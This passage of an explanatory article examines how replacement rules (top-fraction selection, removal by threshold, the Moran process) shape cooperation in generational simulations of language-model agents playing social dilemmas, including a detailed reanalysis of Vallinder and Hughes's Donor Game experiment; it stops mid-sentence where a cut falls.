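# Selection and replacement rules in evolutionary simulations of language-model agents

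## How a generational experiment with language-model agents works

A generational experiment with language-model agents is a computer simulation in which a population of AI agents plays a game repeatedly while the experimenter keeps replacing some agents with new ones made from those that remain. Researchers run these experiments to study what happens to cooperation when many AI systems act for different people and users or companies copy the more successful ones. The mathematics comes from evolutionary game theory, which began in biology and describes how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. The players are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

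A language model produces text in response to text. In these experiments, an agent is a language model together with a text prompt that contains the rules of the game, a record of what has happened so far and, usually, a few sentences on how that agent should play. All the agents in a population often run on the same model, in which case only those few sentences distinguish one agent from another. Replacing an agent means discarding one piece of text and writing another, without changing the model.

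### The cycle

In each generation, the agents play, the program adds up what each has earned (its payoff), some agents leave, and new ones replace them. Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, built an early and very simple version. Each of their 30 agents had a personality description of about a dozen words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". A small language model took this description as input and output which of two moves such a person would make after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Every agent then played every other, and the program averaged each agent's payoffs. For each place in the next generation, the program picked a parent at random, favoring agents with higher average payoffs, and copied its description to the new agent. In 5% of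 cases, the model first rephrased the description to sound slightly more cooperative or more selfish. The simulation ran for 1,000 generations.

Other designs follow the same cycle but differ in how agents choose moves and how many agents are replaced at a time. Some query the model at every move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, instead asked models to write a complete strategy in ordinary language, had a model turn it into computer code, and let the code play matches of 1,000 rounds. Some designs replace a whole generation at once, while others replace half of it or a single agent.

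### The games

Nearly all of these experiments use social dilemmas, which are games where each player earns more by not cooperating, but the group earns more if everyone cooperates.

In the **Donor Game**, the program pairs agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up some units so that the recipient gains more. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) start every agent with 10 units and double whatever a donor gives up. A donor who gives 5 units falls from 10 to 5 while the recipient rises from 10 to 20, so the pair gains 5 units in total. These gains compound over twelve rounds. If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units; if every donor gives everything, the average is 30,720. Partners never meet twice, so generosity can benefit a donor only through reputation, because later donors see how their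 recipient treated someone else.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors score only 2 points in total, compared with 6 for two cooperators. Experimenters usually repeat the game between the same players so that a player can respond to defection by defecting in a later round. The best-known strategy that does this, Tit-for-Tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

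The **Public Goods Game** extends the conflict to a group. Each of *n* players keeps one unit or contributes it. The program multiplies the total contribution by a factor *k* and divides the result equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. With *n_c* contributors, everyone receives *k n_c / n*, and those who kept their unit have 1 more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set *k* to 2. In a group of four, a player who contributes 1 unit then gets back only 2/4 = 0.5 from that contribution, but each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. In a group of 64, the return from a player's own contribution falls to about 0.03.

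### What makes the cycle evolutionary

Playing and replacing do not by themselves amount to evolution. The usual test comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ in their traits, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, though he also offers his own reformulations. Researchers who experiment with language models generally call the three principles variation, selection and transmission.

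Variation can come from the model's randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. At zero it always picks the most likely one, and at higher values identical prompts yield different strategies. Variation can also come from an explicit instruction. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) told a model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" and left it free to add or drop sentences and constraints. Any change between what the program copies and what the new agent receives counts as mutation, whether a random number generator or a language model makes it.

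Transmission means passing on text, either loosely or exactly. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a newcomer is shown the strategies and scores of all six survivors and told to modify this advice into a strategy of its own. It has, in effect, six parents, and inheritance and mutation happen in one step. In the 2025 experiment of Willis and colleagues, a newcomer inherits only a label ("aggressive", "cooperative" or "neutral"), which is copied exactly. For each match it uses a strategy drawn from the 25 that the model wrote under that label, so its behaviour varies between matches.

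Selection is the work of the replacement rule, which determines from the payoffs which agents leave and which ones the program copies.

| Experiment | Variation | Transmission | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Arita | A model rephrases 5% of sentences towards cooperation or selfishness | The parent's personality sentence | Better-paid agents become parents more often |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Sampling at temperature 0.8 | Survivors' strategies, shown in the newcomer's prompt | The richer half stays |
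| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Three attitudes at the start, nothing new afterwards | The attitude label | Better-paid agents are likelier parents; removal is random |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Model and attitude each switch at random with a chance of 0.25% | The choice of model and the attitude label | Agents tend to copy better-paid peers |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A model rewrites the parent's prompt | The rewritten prompt | Bankrupt agents leave; parents come from the five most profitable |

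Transmission needs the most scrutiny from designers, because it can break down in a language model without any sign of failure. If the inherited text has little effect on what the model writes, offspring do not resemble their parents, and the third of Lewontin's principles is not met. The replacement rule can then discard low scorers for any number of generations, but improvements will not accumulate.

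### Fitness, drift and fixation

Fitness here means the number, computed from payoffs, that the replacement rule acts on. The experimenter chooses whether it is a total, an average, or the resources left at the end. As Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton explain in *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a strategy's fitness in a game depends on the make-up of the population as well as on the strategy itself: in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns 5 points a round when everyone else cooperates unconditionally, but 1 when everyone else defects.

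A population's make-up can also change by chance alone, which is called drift. Suppose that 12 agents, half of them cooperators, all earn the same, and that each of the 12 places in the next generation goes to a copy of an agent picked at random. The expected number of cooperators is still six, but the standard deviation is √(12 × ½ × ½), or about 1.7 agents, so a swing of 14 percentage points in one generation would not be unusual. Drift weakens as populations grow, and with 512 agents the corresponding swing is about 2 points. Many experiments with language models use small populations because every agent costs money to run. Vallinder and Hughes used 12 agents, as did Willis and colleagues in 2025.

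If random copying continues long enough without mutation, one type ends up in every place. This state, called fixation, is permanent because the population has no other type left to copy. Under drift alone, a type's chance of reaching fixation equals its starting share, so a type that begins with 4 of 12 places takes over with probability 1/3, and a single newcomer in a population of *M* takes over with probability 1/*M*. Theorists use these values as a benchmark and say that selection favours a type if it takes over more often than it would under drift. The benchmark does not apply directly where mutation continues, because new types keep arriving, so in their 2026 experiment Willis and colleagues measured average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

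### The replacement rules, and why they need justifying

The rules in use fall into a few families.

- Top-fraction selection, which biologists call truncation selection, keeps a fixed share of the highest scorers and replaces the rest.
- Removal by threshold takes out every agent whose resources fall below a set level, such as zero, however many or few those are.
- The Moran process copies one agent at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, over another that the program picks at random.
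- Pairwise comparison, or the Fermi rule, has an agent compare itself with one other and copy it with a probability that rises with the payoff gap, at a steepness that the experimenter sets through the selection strength, beta.
- Copying on a network limits the choice to an agent's neighbours; in the version that *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* calls imitation of the best, each agent takes over the strategy of the top scorer among its neighbours and itself.

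Most of these rules come from work on organisms or people. The Moran process comes from a 1958 genetics paper, where copying represents birth and removal represents death. Pairwise comparison represents social learning, in which people copy others who are doing well. A prompt can't reproduce or learn from others on its own. Someone has to delete it and put another in its place, so a replacement rule in these experiments is a claim about who does that and what information they use. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, a 2026 paper, makes the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

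Some experimenters explain what real-world process their selection rule represents. Vallinder and Hughes offer two readings of their generation boundary. Either users drop an agent that does worse than its peers, or providers change the prompt or underlying model of agents that underperform. For the Fermi rule, Willis and colleagues (2026) imagine users who tell one another which model and attitude they have chosen and how satisfied they are, but who cannot pass on the exact strategy because they do not know it. They concede that this leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and every preference unrelated to payoff. Both accounts are plausible, but they lead to different rules, and nothing about the agents themselves determines which is right. A firm that retires the worse half of its agents every quarter is doing top-fraction selection, while users who swap tips are doing something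 closer to pairwise comparison.

Human behaviour does not settle the question either. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that, according to some researchers, behavioural experiments show that people imitate quite differently from how the models assume, and that cooperation does not gain as the models predict. In the human experiment of *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, players' moves matched the previous move of their highest-scoring neighbour about 75% of the time. But defection was almost always the highest-scoring move, so anyone who simply defected looked like an imitator.

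Mutation is the other borrowed part that fits language-model agents badly. In a standard model such as that of *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, a mutating player replaces its strategy with one drawn uniformly at random from a defined set, so mutation favours no strategy over another. A language model draws on its training, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that it makes targeted modifications instead of random ones. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) explains that the norms that emerge in populations of such agents therefore depend on the model's built-in leanings, the sampling settings and the wording of the prompt, as well as on any selection.

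### Where a rising curve can come from

The typical result of a generational experiment is a curve of average cooperation against generation number, and a rising curve invites the conclusion that cooperators outcompeted the rest. The average has two moving parts, however. If a share *q* of the population belongs to a type that cooperates with frequency *p₁*, and the others cooperate with frequency *p₂*, then

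average cooperation = *q p₁* + (1 − *q*) *p₂*.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" only for the case in which *p₁* and *p₂* stay fixed and only *q* changes. If *p₁* = 0.8, *p₂* = 0.2 and the two types have equal shares, the average is 0.5. If selection then raises the first type's share to 75%, the average rises to 0.65. The average also rises to 0.65 if the shares stay equal and the rewriting step raises the second type from 0.2 to 0.5, so the same curve can appear without any selection.

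The model may account for much of a curve's height and some of its slope. A model whose training inclined it to cooperate fills the first generation with agents that return favours, so cooperation scores well. Under identical rules, another model may fill it with defectors. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times more often than its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini. The game's payoffs also matter. Suzuki and Arita awarded 4 points for mutual cooperation instead of the usual 3, which halves the gain from betraying a cooperator from 2 points to 1. The replacement rule determines how much such a gain counts, and a rule that keeps the top half treats a lead of one unit the same as a lead of a thousand. Mutation may also introduce a bias, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes raise about their own results.

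The remaining factor is chance, including when a run happens to stop. In a trial that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, the rate of cooperation stayed near 0.2 for about 300 generations, later rose above 0.7, and then dropped to about 0.1. If the trial had ended at the peak, its curve would have shown cooperation evolving.

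## Keeping the top scorers, or removing agents that run out of resources

Experimenters who want successful agents to multiply can use top-fraction selection, which compares agents with one another, or removal by threshold, which holds each agent to a fixed standard. Morsky and Bauch (2017), in *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices*, call top-fraction selection "dependent truncation", because the score an agent needs to survive depends on how the others did, and removal by threshold "independent truncation". As they define both rules, all survivors reproduce at the same rate, however far above the cutoff they scored.

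### How top-fraction selection works

With *N* agents and a share τ to keep, the program goes through four steps after each generation:

1. It computes each agent's fitness from the payoffs.
2. It sorts the agents from highest to lowest.
3. It keeps the first τ*N* agents and deletes the others.
4. It fills the empty places with new agents made from the survivors, each of whom is equally likely to be a parent.

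If the top-scoring half of the agents stay, each survivor fills an average of two places in the next generation, its own and one descendant's, while the agents that are removed fill none.

When a program keeps the top scorers, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose it keeps the top six of 12 agents, and the sixth finishes with 1,001 units and the seventh with 1,000. The sixth survives and the seventh is removed, and the same would happen if the sixth had finished with a million. If the program instead copied agents in proportion to payoff, these two would have almost equal chances of being copied.

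The rule removes a fixed share of agents even when all of them do equally well. If 12 agents cooperate fully and earn the same score, six are still removed, and the code's tie-breaking method determines which six. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so if the program lists survivors ahead of newcomers, the survivors win every tie and no newcomer gets established. Shuffling the list before sorting avoids this by making the choice random. In practice, scores usually differ a little because some agents had luckier pairings, and the rule then removes unlucky agents just as it would less skilled ones.

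The share of agents kept also affects which strategies survive. Morsky and Bauch varied this share in two games. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but a player who sets out alone does badly. In the Hawk–Dove game, aggressive "hawks" take a prize from peaceful "doves" but injure each other. Keeping only the very best performers produced more cooperation in the Stag Hunt and less in the Hawk–Dove game, and keeping a larger share did the reverse. Morsky and Bauch argue that keeping a small share favours strategies with widely varying scores, since only the best results count, while keeping a large share favours strategies that avoid the worst results. Scores vary more for cooperators in the Stag Hunt and for hawks in the Hawk–Dove game. Their agents stood on a grid and competed only with neighbours, but the argument about variance does not depend on the grid.

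### Why ranking within one population favours defectors

A population is well mixed if every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose six agents always cooperate, six always defect, and each plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent. A cooperator earns 3 points from each of the five other cooperators and nothing from the six defectors, for a total of 15. A defector earns 5 points from each of the six cooperators and 1 from each of the five other defectors, for a total of 35. Every defector outscores every cooperator, so keeping only the top-scoring half removes all the cooperators.

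Making defection less profitable does not help. If a defector earned 3.01 points from a cooperator instead of 5, it would finish with about 23 points, and the cut would still remove every cooperator. With *n_C* cooperators and *n_D* defectors at the original payoffs, a defector's lead is

5*n_C* + (*n_D* − 1) − 3(*n_C* − 1) = 2*n_C* + *n_D* + 2,

which is positive for every mixture. Defectors therefore fill the surviving places first, and their number doubles on average until they fill them all. One defector among 11 cooperators becomes two, then four, then eight, and the next cut leaves nobody else. Meanwhile, the total that the 12 agents earn falls from 385 points to 132. The fall has no effect on who survives, because the program compares agents only with others in the same population.

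This argument assumes that scores average over many opponents. Suppose instead that each agent in a large, evenly divided population meets just one random opponent. A quarter of the agents are then defectors who met a cooperator (5 points), a quarter cooperators who met a cooperator (3), a quarter defectors who met a defector (1), and a quarter cooperators who met a defector (0). The top half contains as many cooperators as defectors, so the cut doesn't change their shares of the population. More games per generation make the ranking more accurate, which hurts cooperators in a one-shot dilemma.

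In the Donor Game, a gift hurts the donor's rank because it both lowers the donor's own total and raises the total of a recipient who is competing for the same places among the survivors.

### What repetition and reputation have to add

A cut by rank favours cooperators only if cooperating changes how others treat them enough to put them ahead of defectors. Repeated play can have this effect. Suppose the 12 agents play matches of ten rounds, and two of them use Tit-for-Tat while ten always defect. Each Tit-for-Tat player earns 30 points from the other and 9 from each defector, for a total of 120. Each defector earns 14 points from each Tit-for-Tat player and 10 from each fellow defector, for a total of 118. The two-point lead guarantees that both Tit-for-Tat players survive, and their number doubles on average. A single Tit-for-Tat player would have scored 99 to each defector's 114 and been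 removed at the first cut.

Reputation can have the same effect when partners never meet again. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a standard version of the donation game, in which a donor pays a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. Some agents always give, some never do, and "discriminators" give only to recipients with a good reputation. Consider a large population in which a share *p* are discriminators and the rest never give. Each agent acts as donor *m* times and knows nothing about the recipient the first time. Assume also that refusing to help a known defector does not damage a discriminator's reputation. Discriminators lose *c* on their first, uninformed gift and afterwards gain from one another, so they come out ahead if

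(*m* − 1) *p* (*b* − *c*) > *c*.

When the benefit is twice the cost and each agent has six turns as donor, *p* has to exceed one fifth for cuts by rank to remove the defectors. Below that share, the cuts remove the discriminators just as quickly.

The assumption about justified refusals matters because, if every refusal counts against the donor, discriminators lose standing each time they turn down a defector. Vallinder and Hughes review another weakness of such simple scoring. Once everyone either discriminates or gives to everyone, both types earn the same, so indiscriminate givers can spread, and defectors can then exploit them. Theorists have identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad, and under all eight a donor in good standing may refuse a recipient in bad standing without penalty. Applying such a norm requires knowing whom the recipient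 dealt with, as well as what the recipient did.

### Vallinder and Hughes's experiment

Vallinder and Hughes started this line of research with an experiment that combined top-fraction selection with a reputation system of that kind, without telling the agents which norm to follow. In each of 10 generations, 12 agents played 12 rounds of the Donor Game, and the richer half survived. They made five runs each with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same model for every agent in a run. A run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini.

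Each agent first reasons briefly about the game and writes its strategy in one sentence. It then alternates between donor and recipient. When it is the donor, its prompt includes its strategy, the round, the generation and both players' resources. The prompt also shows a chain of up to three past donations, each as a share of the giver's resources: what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given one round earlier, and what that partner's own partner had given the round before that. Agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they cannot plan a betrayal for the last one.

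The program plays each generation's game twice, so that no agent gains from being a recipient in the last round, and then keeps the six richest agents. These survivors keep their strategies. Six new agents adapt their strategies from the survivors' strategies and scores, which the prompt describes as advice from the best-performing half.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
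| Outcome of the five runs | Cooperation rose in three | Several rose, then collapsed | Resources declined in all five |
| Change in average donation per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Generations that favoured more generous agents, best run | 6 | Not stated | 2 |
| Encounters with punishment, when available | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |

The curves in the paper show average final resources, which exaggerate changes in generosity because gains compound over the 12 rounds. If every donor always gives 45% of what it has, the average agent finishes with about 259 units. At 50% it finishes with about 394, and at 80% with about 5,400. A moderate change in giving can therefore produce a steep curve. The larger totals don't affect the ranking, since multiplying everyone's total by ten keeps the order the same.

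#### The first generation

In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation. In the two where it failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population is bound to end in mutual defection if initial cooperation falls below some threshold. This is plausible under the theory above, because conditional cooperators need enough partners of their own kind before they outrank defectors. But the evidence is thin. If first-generation donations had no influence on the outcome, the two failed runs would still have the lowest averages one time in ten, and the higher of the two is three percentage points below the lowest successful run. The supplement plots ten further Claude runs with the same settings, which would allow a better test.

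If the first generation does decide the outcome, much of the difference between models arises before the replacement rule removes any agents. Claude's agents began with more generous strategies than GPT-4o's, although in the best runs they were not much more generous than Gemini's.

#### Whether the cut favoured generous agents

The printed strategies can be used to estimate when giving more would have benefited an agent. An agent that gives one more unit becomes the recipient in the next round and receives double whatever its new partner gives, so it recovers the unit only if its gift leads that partner to give at least half a unit more. If the two own similar amounts, the agent gains only if the partner's donation rises by more than half a percentage point for each extra percentage point the agent gave.

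Vallinder and Hughes print three of Claude's first-generation strategies, all of which set the donation from a plain average of the visible chain. Once three past donations are visible, the recipient's own last donation therefore counts for one third. In the three tenth-generation strategies they print, it counts for 76%, 85% and 90%. By this estimate, only the late strategies return enough to make generosity profitable. GPT-4o's first-generation example instead adds ten points if the recipient gave more than 50% and subtracts ten otherwise. In a population that gives about 20%, an agent that raised its donation to 30% would get nothing for it. Six Claude examples are too few to establish how common such strategies were, but they show the kind of change that would make a cut by rank favour cooperators.

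A more direct measure compares how much the surviving and removed agents had donated before each cut. In Claude's best run, the survivors had donated more in six of ten generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes take this as a sign that norms in Claude's population rewarded cooperators, but describe the effect as apparently quite weak. If generosity did not affect survival, the survivors would still have donated more in six or more of ten generations about 38% of the time. The comparison also covers only one run per model, chosen because it ended with the most resources. Selection for generosity probably explains only part of the rise, and Vallinder and Hughes also consider that Claude may tend to write more generous strategies for newcomers, whichever agents survive.

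Their variations support the idea that reputation matters. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, and not the two earlier ones in the chain, Claude's rise shrank and Gemini's disappeared. The longer chain may help because it lets an agent distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one, or because it shows more about how generous the population is. Multiplying gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 left the pattern across models unchanged.

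#### The option to punish

In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending *x* units to take away 2*x*. Claude's average final resources rose further, and more of its runs improved. Gemini's fell substantially because its agents punished in about one encounter in seven, while GPT-4o's changed little.

Claude's 0.06% is between two and four punishments across all five runs, depending on whether both plays of each generation count. So few punishments can hardly have disciplined free-riders directly. The possibility of punishment may have deterred them, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. Alternatively, the improvement may reflect the large differences between runs.

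Keeping only the top scorers also gives agents a reason to punish that is unrelated to fairness. A donor that gives up 10 units to destroy 20 of a rival's units gains 10 units relative to that rival, and may overtake it. The published figures do not separate this motive from an attempt to enforce a norm.

#### How far the results carry over

All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Defection rose sharply between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, so these results cannot substitute for tests of newer models. They are still good evidence that the same rule, game and prompts can produce opposite trends in different models.

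### Removing agents below a threshold

When a simulation removes agents only if they fall below a fixed level, an agent's survival doesn't depend on whether other agents did better. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, describe this as selection for adequacy, in which agents that reach the threshold gain nothing more by exceeding it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the choice of rule matters. In a large, well-mixed population where a share *x* cooperates, cooperators average 3*x* points per game and defectors average 1 + 4*x*. The table compares keeping the top-scoring half of agents with setting a survival threshold of 2 points.

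| Cooperators at the start | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Keeping the top half | Removing everyone below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 40% cooperators in the next generation, then none | Nobody leaves |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | No cooperators remain | Cooperators leave; the defectors then average 1 point and die out |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | No cooperators remain | Everyone leaves at once |

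Defectors score higher in every row, but under the threshold rule their lead has no effect as long as both types earn enough to survive. The threshold rule also removes defectors if they destroy the cooperation they depend on and then earn too little. Top-fraction selection would still keep half of a population of defectors, however little they earned.

Zhang and Morsky find similar behaviour in the Hawk–Dove game. Their hawks earn 45 against a dove and lose 25 against another hawk, while a dove earns 5 against a hawk and 15 against another dove. At a threshold of 10, every population with up to 50% hawks keeps its initial mixture. Above 15, no mixture can last. A flat curve in such an experiment may therefore mean only that no agent fell below the threshold, and the final mixture may depend mostly on the initial one.

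Extinction is less likely if agents interact only with neighbours, because cooperators can survive in clusters, which a well-mixed population lacks. On Morsky and Bauch's grid, agents scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When agents stayed in place, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increased cooperation because only clusters of cooperators could still support themselves.

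When agents are removed for falling below a threshold, the number removed varies with the conditions, which makes the conditions harder to compare. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, the same bankruptcy rule removed an average of 0.74 agents per round in one market and 1.99 in the other. More removals bring in more newcomers and give a rewriting step more chances to change behaviour. Designers can fix either the number of removals or the standard agents have to meet, but not both.

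### A simulation in which agents can starve

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how moral dispositions spread in a simulation that removes agents when they run out of health points. The agents run on GPT-5-mini and live in a text-based society of hunter-gatherers. They lose health gradually and through injuries, and die when it reaches zero. They also die at the age of 20, however healthy they are.

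Eight agents start with 20 health points each, two for each of four moral types:

- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about relatives and may harm anyone else.
- Selfish agents want to live long and have many children, but give those children no help.

Agents regain health by collecting plants, hunting or robbing others. Hunting yields more than gathering but is dangerous alone, which encourages teamwork. Agents can also give health points away, send messages and fight. An agent older than four with at least 12 health points can reproduce, which uses up 10 of them, and the child starts with 3. Children inherit their parent's moral type without mutation. The founders begin at age 10 and a run lasts up to 80 steps, so a type can persist only through its descendants.

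The baseline has abundant resources, two rounds of communication before each round of hunting or gathering, and visible moral types. Three other settings each change one of these conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive at the end.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
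| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ziheng and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But in the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Kin-focused agents, which cooperate with relatives and are free to rob everyone else, survived most often there. They also survived most often when the baseline was repeated with two other models, Qwen-3.5 (7 of 8 runs) and Kimi-K2.5 (5 of 8).

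The other settings had only four runs each, so a lead of three survivals to two is a difference of one run. A type also counts as surviving whether it has one living member or ten. Because each type starts with two agents, a couple of early deaths can eliminate it by chance, and the simulation has no neutral control to show how often this happens.

Part of the selfish type's disadvantage comes from its definition. A child with 3 health points usually needs food from a parent, and the selfish prompt tells parents not to provide any. Ziheng and colleagues chose this deliberately, comparing selfish agents to fish and other species that have many offspring and do not raise them. They reasoned that a selfish agent that cared for its children would be hard to tell apart from a kin-focused one. The low survival of selfish agents could therefore reflect poor parenting as much as a failure to cooperate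 with neighbours. A selfish type that fed its own children but cheated everyone else would separate the two explanations, and the kin-focused agents come close to that type.

In one run with a single round of communication, a kin-focused parent reproduced at 15 health points, which left it with 5. It gave 2 to the child, failed to find enough plants and starved, and the child died soon after. Two points can decide whether a family line continues when an agent is near zero, but they would make no difference to an agent with 30. Under top-fraction selection, a point matters most to agents in the middle of the ranking, however many points they have.

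Agents could die from attacks as well as starvation. In one run with scarce resources, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the others eliminate the two selfish agents. One of the selfish agents was already planning to attack the other, which it considered its most dangerous competitor. Both had died without children by step 15. When agents can kill one another, their choices become part of the replacement rule, so a type's survival depends on how other agents judge it as well as how well it gathers resources.

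The printed prompt and the table of settings differ in places, so anyone repeating the simulation would need to check its parameters. For example, the prompt gives agents a figure of around 13 health points for prey, while the table lists an average of 5.

### Telling agents the rule

Vallinder and Hughes tell every agent in the system prompt that its goal is to have as many units as possible after the final round, and that "the best-performing half of agents will survive to the next generation". These statements can create conflicting incentives. An agent that only wants many units has no reason to mind if others become rich, whereas one that wants to be in the top half benefits when others lose, so it has a reason to give less and punish more. Telling agents about the selection rule could also encourage cooperation if those that expect to continue playing plan further ahead, although their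 records of past donations do not carry over between games.

Either way, the sentence can affect play from the first round of the first generation, before the program has removed anyone. So the models may differ partly in how they respond to hearing that they are competing to survive. A rise over later generations could also come from both selection and agents trying to anticipate it, especially since newcomers learn that the advice they receive comes from the best-performing half.

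Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to exclude this possibility. Their agents never learn how they earn money or that they can go bankrupt, which the paper notes as a difference from the Donor Game experiment. The agents also solve arithmetic problems instead of playing a game with each other, use a newer model and face a different removal rule, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of telling agents about selection. The hunter-gatherers know even more than Vallinder and Hughes's agents, because their prompt describes the size of their family at the end of the simulation as their "ultimate success metric". None of the three experiments includes runs that differ only in what the agents know about selection.

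An experimenter could easily make this comparison by running the Donor Game with and without the sentence about survival, and in each case removing either the lowest scorers or agents chosen at random. The first generation alone would show whether the sentence changes donations, since no selection has happened yet. At the prices Vallinder and Hughes paid, one generation of Claude agents would cost about a dollar.

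## Replacing one agent at a time in proportion to payoff

The Moran process replaces a single agent in each generation. Payoffs influence which agent the program copies but not which one it removes, so a low earner can survive by luck and the best-paid agent can disappear at any time. As Knight and colleagues set it out, a generation has four steps:

1. The agents play, and the program computes each agent's fitness.
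2. It picks one agent to copy. Each agent's chance equals its share of the population's total fitness.
3. It picks one agent to remove, with the same chance for every agent.
4. It puts the copy in the removed agent's place.

The program repeats these steps until every agent is of the same type.

In the earlier example, six cooperators have 15 points each and six defectors have 35. The cooperators hold 90 of the 300 points, so the program copies a cooperator with probability 30%. It removes a defector half the time. The number of cooperators therefore rises by one with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, falls by one with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, and otherwise stays the same. Keeping the top half would have removed all six cooperators at once.

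In general, if *j* of *N* agents belong to type A, with fitness *f_A*, and the rest belong to type B, with fitness *f_B*, then

P(A gains a member) = [*j f_A* / (*j f_A* + (*N* − *j*) *f_B*)] × (*N* − *j*)/*N*

P(A loses a member) = [(*N* − *j*) *f_B* / (*j f_A* + (*N* − *j*) *f_B*)] × *j*/*N*

Dividing the second line by the first leaves only *f_B*/*f_A*. This ratio determines which type eventually takes over. It is written γ_*j* because it usually changes with the number of A agents.

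Theorists often define fitness as 1 − *w* + *w*π, where π is the payoff and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. At *w* = 0 payoffs have no effect, and at *w* = 1 fitness equals payoff.

### The chance of taking over

Let φ_*j* be the probability that type A takes over when it has *j* members. After one generation it has one more member, one fewer or the same number, so φ_*j* is an average of φ_*j*+1, φ_*j*−1 and φ_*j*, weighted by the chances of each. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, rearrange this to show that each extra member adds γ_*j* times as much to the chance of takeover as the member before it. The chance is 0 with no members and 1 with *N*, so all the additions must sum to 1. This gives the fixation formula for a type that starts with *i* members:

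φ_*i* = (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{i−1} γ₁γ₂…γ_*k*) / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} γ₁γ₂…γ_*k*)

If both types always earn the same, every γ is 1, so the numerator equals *i* and the denominator equals *N*. The chance of takeover is then the type's starting share, *i*/*N*, which is the neutral benchmark.

The formula shows that the Moran process is much gentler than top-fraction selection. In the earlier ten-round example, top-fraction selection would remove the lone Tit-for-Tat player among 11 defectors at the first cut. Under the Moran process with fitness equal to total payoff, the number of Tit-for-Tat players falls with probability 7.7% and rises with probability 6.7% in the first generation. Once there are two, they earn slightly more than the defectors, and their lead grows as their number increases. Tit-for-Tat eventually takes over with probability 16%, nearly twice the neutral probability of 8.3%.

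### The one-third law

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, found a simple test for when a lone newcomer beats the neutral benchmark. Let *a* be what an A agent earns against another A and *b* what it earns against a B. Let *c* be what a B agent earns against an A and *d* what it earns against another B. The test concerns games in which each type does best against itself (*a* > *c* and *d* > *b*), as with Tit-for-Tat and constant defection. A then earns less than B when A is rare and more when A is common, and the two break even when A's share of a large population is

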